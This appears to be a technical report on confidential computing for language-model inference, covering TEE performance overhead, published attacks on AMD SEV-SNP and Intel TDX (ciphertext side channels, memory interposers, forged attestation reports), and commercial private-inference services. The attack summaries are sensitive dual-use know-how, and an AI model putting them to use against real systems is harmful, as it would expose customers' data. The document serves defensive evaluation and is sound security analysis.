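NVIDIA published its own comparison in July 2026, using Qwen3.5-397B on B300s with patched software. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, or a 2% loss. The measured throughput losses ranged from 1.0% to 7.5%, so the advertised loss is near the low end.

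Protecting some features adds unusually high overhead. Speculative decoding requires extra communication between the processor and GPU, and Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%. A service that isn't busy may hardly slow down. Yin and Wang measured a loss of only 1.1% when requests arrived at a limited rate, because the hardware had spare capacity.

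The protection generally slows training more than well-configured inference, because the GPUs have to combine their results at every training step. Khan and colleagues found that training steps on eight B200s took 11 to 13% longer, or 24% longer with low-precision arithmetic. Verma and Drean measured throughput losses of 18 to 21% when they updated all of a model's weights, and 30 to 32% when they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA does less arithmetic per step but needs much of the same communication.

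### Which earlier bottlenecks have gone

Early results for a single H100 were encouraging. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reported throughput losses of 4 to 8%, which shrank as batches and prompts grew. Large models were a problem because data moving between confidential VMs with one GPU each had to pass through the processors, which limited transfers to 3 gigabytes per second instead of 40.

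NVIDIA removed this bottleneck within a single server in April 2025 by releasing a protected mode for eight Hopper GPUs. Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes per second between two next-generation B300 GPUs in the same confidential VM.

In confidential mode, data moves between the processor and GPU only slightly faster on the B300 than on the older H200. The transfer rate fell from 55 to about 11 gigabytes per second on the B300, and from 55 to 10 on the H200. As GPUs get faster, this fixed transfer delay takes up a larger share of each step. Hopper's network switches can also still add up results for the GPUs, but Blackwell's can't because its design doesn't give them access to unencrypted data.

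Confidential mode still blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, so a service that spreads one model over several servers has to send that traffic through the servers' CPUs. Khan and colleagues did not measure this effect, so their low overhead figures apply only to models that fit in one server.

### Costs that throughput figures leave out

With its usual loading method, vLLM took 287 seconds to load the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model onto a confidential B300. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader that keeps several encrypted channels ready. Loading time matters when a service adds machines to meet rising demand, because customers wait while the new machines load.

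Measured attestation times vary with what the service checks. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds for a TDX confidential VM and its GPU, but they ran the verifier on the same machine and skipped some checks that their pre-production hardware couldn't pass. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a more thorough system on AMD hardware. Attestation there took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the AI agent, and attesting a user's input and output added about 0.2 seconds. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it need not slow down each request. If the bank demanded fresh evidence for every session, it would wait for at least part of this process each time.

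Confidential hardware is also harder to share. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues noted that NVIDIA's confidential mode did not support splitting one GPU among several customers, so a company with a small model had to pay for a whole GPU. On the B300, the host assigns GPUs in groups of one, two, four or eight, so a customer who needs three has to take four. The customer also can't verify the host software that sets up the connections within a group, which is a security gap.

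If many requests begin with the same text, a service can save time by calculating the KV cache for that text once and reusing it. But Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLMs in Cloud* that sharing these caches between customers can leak prompts. For example, an unusually fast reply might reveal that another customer had recently sent the same text. To guard against this, a service can keep each customer's cache separate, though it then has to repeat some work. The bank could still reuse the cache for its own standard instructions across thousands of loan files.

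Protection also slows moving a cache out of GPU memory to make room and loading it back later. In one test by Yin and Wang, the time to first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds when vLLM had to restore a cache. The same setting change that helped with ordinary requests reduced this to 413 milliseconds.

Engineers also lose some of their usual tools. NVIDIA's profiler turns off its GPU tracing in confidential mode because detailed traces could leak protected data. GPU timers can return negative values, which misleads software that uses them to choose the fastest version of an operation. To trace individual submissions, Khan and colleagues had to switch on the GPU's debug mode, which a service handling real loan files should keep off. They also recorded a 16% loss in an early run where the true figure was 2%, because previous jobs had left the GPU in a bad state that took a reboot to clear.

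If a protected machine costs the same per hour as an ordinary one, a 3% loss of throughput raises the cost of each token by about 3%, but a 35% loss raises it by 54%. Spare capacity and engineering time add further costs.

Small jobs may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that, at 2025 prices, running the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as running it on an Intel CPU with TDX. The CPU's advantage disappeared at batches of 128 requests, and doubling the prompt length could also remove it. A bank might use a CPU to sort incoming letters with a small model, but its loan files would need the GPU.

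## Laboratory attacks on the hardware

Since 2024, researchers have broken into confidential VMs on both AMD and Intel server chips. Some attacks use only software that the host already controls, and the chips are supposed to withstand attacks of this kind. Others require someone to open the server and attach equipment. The bank has reason to treat the two differently, because an administrator can run software remotely but has to visit the data centre to get at a memory module.

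### What repeated ciphertext gives away

Attacks of both kinds exploit the chips' deterministic memory encryption. The ciphertext C of a 16-byte block is

C = E(k, a, P)

where k is the VM's key, a is the block's physical address and P is its contents. The same contents therefore look different at two addresses, but repeat exactly at the same one.

Suppose the bank's software processes a batch of loan files and writes each applicant's credit grade, from A to D, into the same block of memory. The ciphertexts in this table are invented.

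| Loan file | Grade | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 7f3a… |
| 2 | D | c204… |
| 3 | B | 7f3a… |
| 4 | B | 7f3a… |
| 5 | A | 19e8… |

An observer without the key can't decrypt any of these, but can see that files 1, 3 and 4 have the same grade. If the observer submitted the first application and knows it earned a B, they can infer that the other two did too. With a few more known cases, the observer can build a dictionary that translates this block's ciphertext into grades.

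The dictionary is useful only when a block has few possible values. A block holding part of a borrower's letter would rarely repeat, so its ciphertext would reveal little. Cryptographic software is more exposed because it often reads from a small table of values that anyone can calculate, and the secret key determines which entry it reads.

Adding a number that changes with every write would make all five ciphertexts different. Intel's SGX worked this way on consumer chips. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that Intel dropped this method on servers to encrypt up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

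### Attacks through the hypervisor

A hypervisor that can read a VM's encrypted memory can look for such repeats without any special equipment. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) describes a way to make SEV-SNP produce them. The hypervisor can move a VM's encrypted pages to different physical addresses. The chip re-encrypts each page for its new address, and the same contents at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. By choosing the addresses, the hypervisor can compare the ciphertext of a secret block with that of contents it already knows, and a match reveals the secret.

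A 16-byte block has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to try, so the researchers used the victim program's memory accesses to isolate one byte at a time, which leaves only 256 possibilities. *Heracles* reports that they recovered data including kernel memory, cryptographic keys and user passwords, and hijacked a web session. *Relocate-Vote* uses the same page-moving command to distinguish common values in memory from uncommon ones. Shen and Qin cite a 2025 attack that used repeated ciphertext to steal the inputs of neural networks running in a TEE.

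AMD's remedy is ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. Asad and colleagues say that it closes this channel on current chips but that older ones remain exposed. AMD introduced the feature with its Zen 5 processors, sold for servers as the EPYC 9005 series, so a bank whose VM runs on an earlier generation can't rely on it.

A hypervisor can also interfere with a VM by sending it interrupts. An interrupt, such as one signalling that network data has arrived, makes a processor pause its current work and run a short routine called a handler. *Heckler* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) showed that a malicious hypervisor can inject interrupts that the VM would not normally receive. Some handlers change values that the interrupted program then uses. If such a handler ran just after a program had checked a password, it could overwrite the "no" that the check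 returned. The researchers used this to break both the secrecy and the integrity of confidential VMs.

Many of these attacks work only if the hypervisor acts at the right moment. It can do this by single-stepping the VM, which means setting a timer so short that the VM stops after almost every instruction. The hypervisor takes a measurement at each stop before letting the VM continue, which can reveal a signal that would be hard to make out in a measurement over a whole second. Shen and Qin note that SEV-SNP still permits single-stepping, and that attackers have extracted cryptographic secrets from the processor's performance counters and power readings.

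Intel's confidential VMs leak information in similar ways. AMD's *TDXRay*, a bulletin about other researchers' work on Intel TDX, describes a toolkit that lets the host trace which memory pages, and even which 64-byte cache lines, a VM uses. A tokenizer looks up text fragments in a table, so a trace this detailed might reveal something about the bank's prompts.

### StackWarp and the problem of severity scores

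While a program runs, it keeps a list called the stack, which records, among other things, where to resume after each function finishes. The processor tracks the top of this list with a stack pointer. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found that a hypervisor could shift this pointer inside a confidential VM by flipping an undocumented setting on an AMD core while the VM uses the same core's other thread. The VM then resumes at the wrong point or reads the wrong value, even though the hypervisor never reads the VM's memory.

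The attack needs simultaneous multithreading, which lets two threads share a core. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026), an announcement from the researchers' institute, reports demonstrations against the remote-login program OpenSSH, the administrator command sudo, and RSA keys. An attacker could skip a password check or take over the whole VM.

AMD nevertheless scored the flaw at 3.2 out of 10, or "low", on one version of the standard severity scale, and 4.6, or "medium", on a newer version. A flaw gets a lower score if the attacker needs administrator privileges. That makes sense for most software, but the bank bought a confidential VM so that it wouldn't have to trust the host's administrators. AMD also scored the flaw as causing no loss of confidentiality, which seems inconsistent with the attack on RSA keys.

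AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series as affected. AMD released the first fixes in July 2025, six months before the researchers published.

### Interfering with the processor that guards the VM

AMD's design relies on the Secure Processor to start each VM, keep its records and sign its attestation reports. In 2026, a group at ETH Zurich published attacks that corrupt this processor's access to main memory without attacking its own software.

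An EPYC processor consists of several pieces of silicon connected by a network called Infinity Fabric. The motherboard's start-up firmware sets some of the network's routes. AMD doesn't trust this firmware, because the host can replace it, so the Secure Processor is supposed to check the routes. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) changed the routes so that the Secure Processor's writes didn't reach their destination while it was setting up the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each memory page. With the table corrupted, the hypervisor could read and write the VM's memory.

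They could also forge attestation reports and run the victim's VM in debug mode without any SEV-SNP mechanism detecting it. A forged report would therefore have passed the bank's line-by-line check. The attack needs no physical access and doesn't depend on single-stepping.

*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) redirected the Secure Processor's memory accesses by a different route and made it write values chosen by the attacker. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the Secure Processor ignore the processor's caches and work from out-of-date memory, which let the hypervisor switch on debug mode in a fully attested VM. Staleus worked every time on the two chips tested, one Zen 4 and one Zen 5.

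AMD accepted that Staleus falls within its threat model and issued an advisory. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* attributes Fabricked to a missing check in the Secure Processor's firmware on some Zen 5 products and lists firmware fixes.

Staleus does not apply to Intel TDX, which has no equivalent of the Secure Processor at its root. The Fabricked researchers wanted to examine Intel's chips too, but gave up because Intel's checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. So the lack of a published attack of this kind on TDX may only mean that TDX is harder to study.

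### The root seed of EPYC Milan

A firmware fix does little good if an attacker can restore the old version, so AMD ties each chip's signing key to the firmware version. Shen and Qin broke this protection on the EPYC 7003 series, known as Milan, the first EPYC generation with SEV-SNP.

Each Milan chip has a root seed stored in fuses. At start-up, permanent code in the Secure Processor hashes the seed many times and gives the firmware only the result. Firmware version numbers go up to 255, and a higher number means fewer hashes. In simplified form, version 27 receives the seed after 255 − 27 = 228 hashes, and version 28 receives it after 227. Anyone who has the value for version 28 can hash it once to get the value for version 27, but nobody can reverse the hash to get version 28's value from version 27's. If an attacker breaks version 27, AMD can release version 28 and customers can refuse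 anything older.

This protection fails if someone obtains the root seed, since hashing it the right number of times gives the value for any version. Shen and Qin obtained it in two stages:

1. They put old firmware onto the server, using its remote-management controller. A flaw in how the chip decrypts that firmware let them run their own code on the Secure Processor. They call this stage MilanLaunchy.
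2. AMD had prevented software from reading the fuses that hold sensitive values but had not properly prevented it from writing to them. By exploiting this gap, the researchers recovered the seed in two independent ways. They call this stage BadFuse.

They could then sign a report that listed any firmware version they chose, including the newest. The attack runs entirely in software and requires only the privileges a host already has.

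AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first stage a "legacy attack" that AMD fixed in 2021 and that modern firmware prevents. This is true, but the host decides which firmware to install, so it can load the old version, extract the seed, and sign reports as though the machine were up to date. AMD told the researchers that it saw no need to act on the second stage because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

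AMD's answer doesn't help the bank. Requiring recent firmware doesn't protect it on Milan, because a forged report can include whatever version the bank requires. No update can change the permanent start-up code or make an extracted seed secret again. If the host is the adversary, the safest course is to reject all reports from Milan chips.

### Checking that the host has installed a fix

For most of the other software attacks, the bank can raise the minimum version it accepts, but the right minimum can depend on the chip. For StackWarp, AMD's bulletin gives a different minimum for each chip. The microcode (low-level instructions inside the processor) must be at least version DE on Milan chips but only 47 on the related Milan-X, both in hexadecimal. A single threshold for all machines would accept vulnerable ones or reject safe ones.

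The information customers need to verify a fix can also arrive late. AMD published its StackWarp bulletin on 15 January 2026 but did not add the minimum versions for attestation until 27 February. During those six weeks, a customer could read that a fix existed but not which version would prove that the host had installed it.

Some fixes don't change the version number that customers check. In 2025, AMD fixed a flaw that let someone with physical access run code on the Secure Processor. On Milan, AMD left the bootloader's version number unchanged, so customers have to look for the fix in the report's platform information field instead. Another weakness, in signature checking, let an administrator load malicious microcode. AMD rated its severity "high", and some platforms needed a second firmware update before the report could show that the fix was in place.

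The launch measurement may also omit something important. Shen and Qin describe an attack through ACPI tables, which the host supplies to tell an operating system about the machine's hardware. These tables can contain code and the measurement does not cover them, so a malicious host could use them to inject code into the VM's kernel without changing the measurement.

A bank that checks the report only when it first connects could keep using a machine for months after a serious flaw in it becomes public. It should ask for a new report whenever it raises the minimum version it accepts. Installing a fix doesn't protect data the host has already read.

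### Attaching equipment to the memory

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, where it can observe or alter the traffic. In the 2020 paper *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues used this kind of access to watch the memory addresses, which are unencrypted, and work out secrets from the pattern of accesses. Chuang and colleagues say that earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, which made the threat easy to dismiss.

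In 2025, three attacks brought the cost of attacking the hardware down to what a hobbyist could afford. Keysight (2025) puts the interposers used in the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, at $50 to $1,000.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment | Up to about $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| What the interposer does | Records traffic | Redirects memory accesses | Records traffic |
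| Products affected | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers | The same Intel servers, and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 |
| Main result | SGX attestation key | Access to protected memory | Intel attestation key; secret keys from inside an AMD confidential VM |

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, builds a dictionary like the one for the credit grades and uses it to recover the key that signs SGX attestations. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity.

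Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, makes two addresses lead to the same piece of memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through the unprotected address. AMD added its start-up alias check after an earlier attack, BadRAM, which created overlaps by making a memory module report twice its real capacity. Battering RAM gets past the check by creating the overlap only after start-up. A bank that sees "memory alias check complete" in an AMD report can therefore rule out BadRAM but not Battering RAM.

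### TEE.fail

TEE.fail matters most to the bank because it works on DDR5, the memory in the newest servers, and defeats TDX as well as SGX. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and second-hand parts, and recorded the traffic with outdated logic analysers not designed for the task.

Their equipment could watch only one memory channel, and Intel requires at least eight memory modules before it will enable SGX or TDX. The researchers therefore modified the host's operating system to put the data they wanted on the channel they were watching. They also made the processor fetch that data from memory instead of from its caches. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes control of the operating system as an extra requirement and puts the attack time at three minutes. This requirement would hinder an outside burglar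 but not a host, which already controls its own operating system.

The researchers' main target was an enclave that Intel uses to certify the keys behind both SGX and TDX attestation. To sign, this enclave picks a one-time secret number and processes it a few bits at a time, looking up an entry in a small table at each step. With four bits per step, for example, the table would have 16 entries and a 256-bit number would take 64 lookups. The encryption is deterministic, so the researchers could record each entry's ciphertext as the enclave filled the table and recognize it when the enclave read that entry back. The sequence of lookups reveals the one-time number, and anyone who has that number and the signature can calculate the signing key.

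The researchers needed only one signature to extract the key from a fully updated machine that Intel's own service rated "UpToDate", the best status. With the key, they could sign SGX or TDX reports for any software on any computer, without using a TEE.

#### How GPU work passed NVIDIA's check

The researchers also used the same forged reports to bypass NVIDIA's protection without attacking the GPU. They tested two applications that used dstack, a toolkit from Phala for running containers in TDX. One served Jupyter notebooks (interactive documents containing code), and the other was a chat interface for a language model. Both ran with no TEE protection but still passed NVIDIA's attestation, because the researchers presented a report from a genuine GPU in a different computer as their own.

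If an attacker did this to the bank, it would go as follows:

1. The bank asks for evidence about the processor and the GPU.
2. The attacker's ordinary computer produces a TDX report with the measurement the bank expects, the bank's nonce and the attacker's own public key, and signs it with the stolen key.
3. The attacker obtains a genuine report from a confidential GPU elsewhere and includes it.
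4. Both signatures are valid, so the bank sends its loan files to the attacker's computer, which can save them all.

The key hash in the report, which protects the bank against relay attacks, doesn't help here because the attacker can write any key into a forged report. Normally, trusted software in the confidential VM checks that the GPU's report comes from the GPU it is using. If the TDX report is forged, the bank can't be sure this software is running.

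#### Why the result for AMD was different

Chuang and colleagues also attacked a Zen 5 machine that had ciphertext hiding, which can't hide the electrical signals on the memory connection. They extracted signing keys from the OpenSSL encryption library running inside a confidential VM, but did not report extracting AMD's attestation key.

The likely reason is where the signing happens. Intel's signing enclave runs on the main processor cores, and its working data passes through ordinary memory, where an interposer can record it. AMD's Secure Processor signs away from those cores and has its own internal memory, so table lookups like those that revealed Intel's key would not appear on the memory connection.

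This greatly affects who can attack the bank. Someone who extracts an Intel key from one server can impersonate a TDX machine from anywhere. With AMD, the attacker needs an interposer on the machine that runs the bank's VM.

An attacker in that position could still impersonate the bank's VM. The keys the researchers took from OpenSSL are the kind servers use to prove their identity in TLS connections. An attacker who extracted the VM's key could pass on the VM's genuine attestation report, complete the connection in its place and receive the files. Shen and Qin also describe earlier physical attacks on AMD's Secure Processor, in which researchers disturbed its voltage during start-up and extracted signing secrets from the Zen 1 to Zen 3 generations.

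The model provider has a similar problem when many machines share a key. Chuang and colleagues took a key from one machine on Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private programs in SGX. They used it to get the master key that every participating machine holds, which gave them access to the whole network's confidential data. If a model provider gives the same data key to a thousand servers, an attacker has to break only one of them to decrypt the weights.

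### When the host is the one with physical access

Intel and AMD both replied that such attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms which processors the research covers and states that the research doesn't change Intel's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that, for this reason, AMD plans no mitigation.

Both companies had published this limit beforehand, so neither broke a promise. But the limit fits badly with the reason many customers want the technology. Asad and colleagues point out that the company that owns the hardware usually runs the hypervisor too. A customer who uses SEV-SNP to protect data from that company's hypervisor must still trust the same company with physical access to the machine.

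This position is workable if the bank fears a dishonest administrator or an intruder who has broken into the host's network. The host can keep people with administrator passwords physically away from the servers, and an intruder in another country can't install an interposer. The position doesn't work if the bank fears the host as a company, or a government that can compel the host to cooperate. That adversary controls both the operating system and the building, and so has everything TEE.fail requires.

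*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) argues that a cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own machines. This is persuasive for a large cloud company considering a policy of spying on customers. It is less persuasive for a small GPU rental firm with little reputation to lose, or for a company acting under an order it must keep secret.

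These demonstrations don't show how often such attacks occur. Researchers can experiment for months on their own machines. In a working data centre, someone would have to shut down a server, open it and fit the interposer without making colleagues suspicious. But a remote customer would have almost no way to notice a successful attack, because a forged report passes every check and an interposer that only records traffic changes nothing in the VM. A lack of known victims is therefore only weak evidence that no one has been attacked.

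### Proving where a machine is

The bank can be vulnerable to TEE.fail even if its host is honest. An attacker could buy an Intel server, extract its key at home, and use the key to impersonate a machine in the host's data centre. To rule this out, the bank needs evidence of where the machine is, which ordinary attestation doesn't provide.

Proof of Cloud, the design by Rezabek and colleagues, gets this evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records hashes of the software a machine starts and can sign them. The design assumes that the cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its own data centres. The bank then receives a TDX report that leads back to Intel and a TPM report that leads back to the cloud provider. Both contain hashes of the same firmware, kernel and later software, so the bank can check that they match. An attacker with a server at home would have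 no TPM certified by the provider.

A cleverer attacker could rent a genuine cloud machine and combine its TPM report with a TDX report from the server at home. The design prevents this by linking the two reports so that they must come from the same physical machine. Rezabek and colleagues prove formally that this works even if the host's software is malicious, and they built it on Google Cloud machines with TDX. It doesn't yet work with SEV-SNP, because AMD's report covers only the software present at launch, so it contains nothing to compare with the TPM's later entries.

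Proof of Cloud makes the cloud provider's physical security an explicit part of the trusted computing base. The bank can use it to check that its files are going to a particular company's data centre rather than to a machine in someone's home. If the bank doesn't trust that company with physical access, the proof adds no protection.

A simpler method is to keep a list of processors known to be in secure buildings and refuse all others. This is possible because Intel's reports include an identifier unique to each processor. The list also reduces dependence on revocation. Intel can revoke the certificate of a processor whose key has leaked, but only after finding out which processor it was, which a thief has no reason to reveal. A key stolen from an unlisted processor is useless even before Intel learns of the theft. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have begun to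 adopt lists or location checks since TEE.fail. *TEE Anchor* proposes another variation, in which an organization endorses the machines.

### Changing the memory encryption

Location checks don't fix the underlying weakness. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption engine in existing processors with a microcode update, so a fix requires new chips. Encryption that varies with every write also needs extra memory and time to track what changed. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel discontinued the consumer version of SGX partly because of its performance, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

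*SecDDR* (2022) proposes to protect the connection between the processor and the memory. Each memory module would contain its own key and prove its identity when the machine starts. The processor and the module would then agree on a shared key and a counter, which they would use to authenticate the data sent between them. If an interposer redirected or replayed traffic, as in Battering RAM, the authentication code wouldn't match.

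But an authentication code doesn't disguise the data it accompanies. If the processor still encrypted memory deterministically, an interposer that only recorded traffic could keep building its dictionary, so SecDDR alone would not stop TEE.fail. SecDDR would also require new memory modules and processors.

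## Services on offer, and what a customer can check

A bank that accepts the chips' remaining weaknesses still has to find a service that runs on those chips. By early December 2026, several companies were selling or testing confidential inference. Nearly all of them promise that even they can't read the customer's data, so that promise doesn't help the bank choose between them.

Customers can compare services more easily by asking every company the same questions. Which models does the service run? Does it keep customer data hidden from the host, the model provider or both? Who checks the attestation, and do they check it only when the machine starts or every time the customer sends a file? Can outsiders read the serving code, and has anyone independent tested the system?

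The answers show what a company advertises and what a customer can check. They can't show that nobody has read a customer's data, because a remote customer probably wouldn't notice a successful attack on the hardware.

### Consumer systems that came first

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for the model on an iPhone or Mac. Apple makes the chips, hosts the servers and supplies the software, so a user has no second company to rely on. Apple tries to make up for this by opening its software to inspection. It publishes the software image of every release it deploys and adds the image's measurement to a public log. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can decrypt it. An outside company relays the request and hides the user's network address, which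 makes it hard for Apple to steer one person's requests to a server it has tampered with.

Apple has also released the source code of some components, along with a virtual version of the server that researchers can run on a Mac. It offers a bounty of up to $1 million for reports of the most serious kind of flaw. Unlike an audit, a bounty doesn't guarantee that anyone competent has examined the system, but it stays open when the software changes. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for a similar service on ordinary server hardware, describes Apple's system as the state of the art.

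According to gonioai's *OpenAI files confidential S-1, lays out 'benefit everyone' pitch* (2026), an anonymous news digest, Apple announced in June 2026 that new Siri features would use a custom model derived from Google's Gemini and run on Private Cloud Compute. One company's model would then run on another's protected machines, which is closer to what the bank wants.

Google launched its own version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own accelerators. *OpenPcc* describes its privacy claims as difficult to verify, because the code is closed and Google provides no compiled version to inspect. NCC Group, a security consultancy, did examine the system in 2025 and found some flaws, including a timing side channel in the relay that hides users' addresses. It concluded that Google had tightly limited the risk of exposure unless Google as an organization decided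 to expose the data. That should reassure a phone owner who worries about a rogue employee, but a company that competes with Google would care more about the risk that Google itself might choose to expose its data.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (September 2026) announced a persistent memory that works across a user's devices. A service that keeps no data after a request leaves little to steal, but one with persistent memory has to store encrypted data between sessions. Each new version of its software also has to be able to decrypt what the old version stored, so whoever approves new versions controls access to all the stored data.

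Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp summarize a user's unread messages without showing them to Meta. It runs on AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, the same kind of hardware a bank could rent. Two security firms, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, audited it. Trail of Bits found, among other problems, that the software loaded some settings after the launch measurement. A malicious host could have used those settings to run its own code inside an approved confidential VM, and an outsider who only compared measurements would have missed it.

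*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists all three systems as in production. It argues that they give weaker guarantees than end-to-end encryption, because users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, the companies that relay the traffic, and the systems that monitor for abuse.

Apple, Google and Meta also write the software on the user's phone, so they can make it check attestations automatically. This is convenient, but it means the company that runs the service also wrote the program that checks it. A business that connects through an API can write its own verifier or hire someone to write one, but if it does neither, nobody on its side checks the attestations.

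### Checking once, per connection or per request

Attestation at start-up mainly protects the model provider, which needs it before releasing the key to the weights. The bank takes no part in this check. If the service offers no other check, the bank has only the provider's word that this one took place.

Checking the report once per connection protects the bank, because the report contains a hash of the key that secures the connection. While the connection stays open, it ends in the same TEE, so the bank would learn little by asking for another report before each loan file. But if the service spreads requests over many machines, the second file may go to a machine that the bank has never checked, unless the bank encrypts each file for a particular TEE.

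Suppose the bank sends 10,000 loan files in one night. Schambach and colleagues found that attesting a TDX machine and its GPU took 1.16 seconds. Attesting again for every file would take 10,000 × 1.16 seconds, or about 3.2 hours in total. If the bank sent the files over 20 long connections and attested once for each, attestation would take about 23 seconds in total.

Suppose the provider replaces its serving software. If the bank checks only at start-up, it won't notice the change. If it checks each connection, the old machines drop their connections when they shut down, the new ones report a different measurement, and the bank's software stops sending files. Checking every request would catch the change at the same point. It is therefore more important that the customer's own software completes the check before any data leaves than that the service advertises attestation "on every request."

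### OpenAI's Private Inference

OpenAI announced Private Inference on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, its developer conference. Private Inference is one of two parts of a business package called Private Intelligence. The other, Private Safety Processing, is meant to let OpenAI detect misuse without storing customers' data. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese report on the day's 25 launches, summarizes the package in one line.

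On 25 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers had begun testing Private Inference. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI's product page lists the service as an alpha, an early test version, and gives no price. According to the page, the service combines confidential computing with strict, verifiable controls to isolate a customer's data while the model runs. Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026) reports that customers will reach it through OpenAI's programming interface and that companies can register their interest on a form.

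OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* describes a team whose mission is to keep users' data private "even from OpenAI", which a bank should want. It mentions ChatGPT, the programming interface and future consumer devices. This stated aim is more ambitious than that of a cloud company that rents out confidential VMs, which promises only to keep itself from seeing the data and leaves the customer to deal with whoever wrote the software.

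Much less is public about how OpenAI will do this. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (2026), another Chinese news report, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical implementation, the pilot customers, the launch date or the pricing. Most of the bank's questions therefore have no public answer. Faisal writes that the service covers OpenAI's most powerful models, but OpenAI has not published a list. It has also not named the chips, which matter because a report from an EPYC Milan processor would be worthless against a hostile host, and an H100 leaves the traffic between GPUs unencrypted.

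OpenAI does use the phrase "attested confidential environments". At least three quite different services would fit that description:

- OpenAI checks its own machines when they start, and tells customers that the check succeeded.
- The customer receives the signed reports and compares the measurements with values that OpenAI publishes, but can't read the code behind them.
- The customer receives the reports and can also read the code, compile it and calculate the measurement independently.

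In the first case, the bank would have a promise much like the ones it already gets. In the second, it could tell that every machine runs the same software and notice a change, but only OpenAI would know what the software did. Only the third would let the bank, or an auditor it hired, look for a line of code that copies prompts.

OpenAI may find the third hard to offer. The code that serves a large model reveals much about its architecture, which the company wants to keep secret along with the weights. To avoid this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the public loader generic and deliver the secrets later in encrypted form. If the secret part is only a file of numbers, the bank loses nothing by not seeing it. But if it includes program code that handles prompts, the bank again has an unexamined program inside the box, and the public part has to confine it, as GIFT's monitor does with vLLM.

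Software updates are another difficulty, which Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI lists among the open problems in a conference talk (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*). If OpenAI's software changed as often as vLLM does and the company released a new version weekly, an auditor would have to review about 140 changes before each release, and the bank would have to update its list of accepted measurements 52 times a year. If the bank avoided this work by accepting each new measurement automatically, it would lose most of the protection.

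Tetali argues in the talk that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can improve both privacy and safety, though many people regard the two as a trade-off. Any automated safety review has to read the bank's prompt, so the software that does it belongs to the trusted computing base as much as the model's serving software does. The bank should therefore ask for the review software's measurement too.

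Capacity may limit the rollout more than security does. IT之家 reported that Shekar, who leads the project at OpenAI, called the pilot a first step towards private intelligence for everyone and said OpenAI was acquiring confidential computing capacity to expand. If OpenAI's largest models need several servers each, the lack of direct transfers between GPUs and the network could make the protected version much slower, and OpenAI would have to buy more machines or charge more per token.

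A bank that joined the pilot could settle much of this with a few requests, and even a refusal would be informative. It should ask for the raw reports from the processor and the GPU, since a summary from OpenAI would not let it check the signatures. It should also ask who has examined the software behind each measurement, and how much notice the bank will get before the measurement changes.

### Cohere's Model Vault

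Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, has disclosed more. In September 2026, Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere had added confidential computing to Model Vault, an existing product, to hide data from both itself and the cloud provider. The protected version runs Cohere's models in TDX or SEV-SNP confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs.

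Model Vault is single-tenant, meaning each customer has its own copy of the system. The bank's prompts never share a serving program with another company's, which removes the risk that one customer receives another's KV cache. Because its GPUs aren't shared, the bank also pays for them when it has nothing to send.

Cohere registers the reference values for its software with Intel, which can compare them with the measurements from a running machine. If a Cohere administrator secretly started a different version, the comparison would fail. But Cohere supplies the reference values, and Intel has no reason to know whether the registered software saves prompts.

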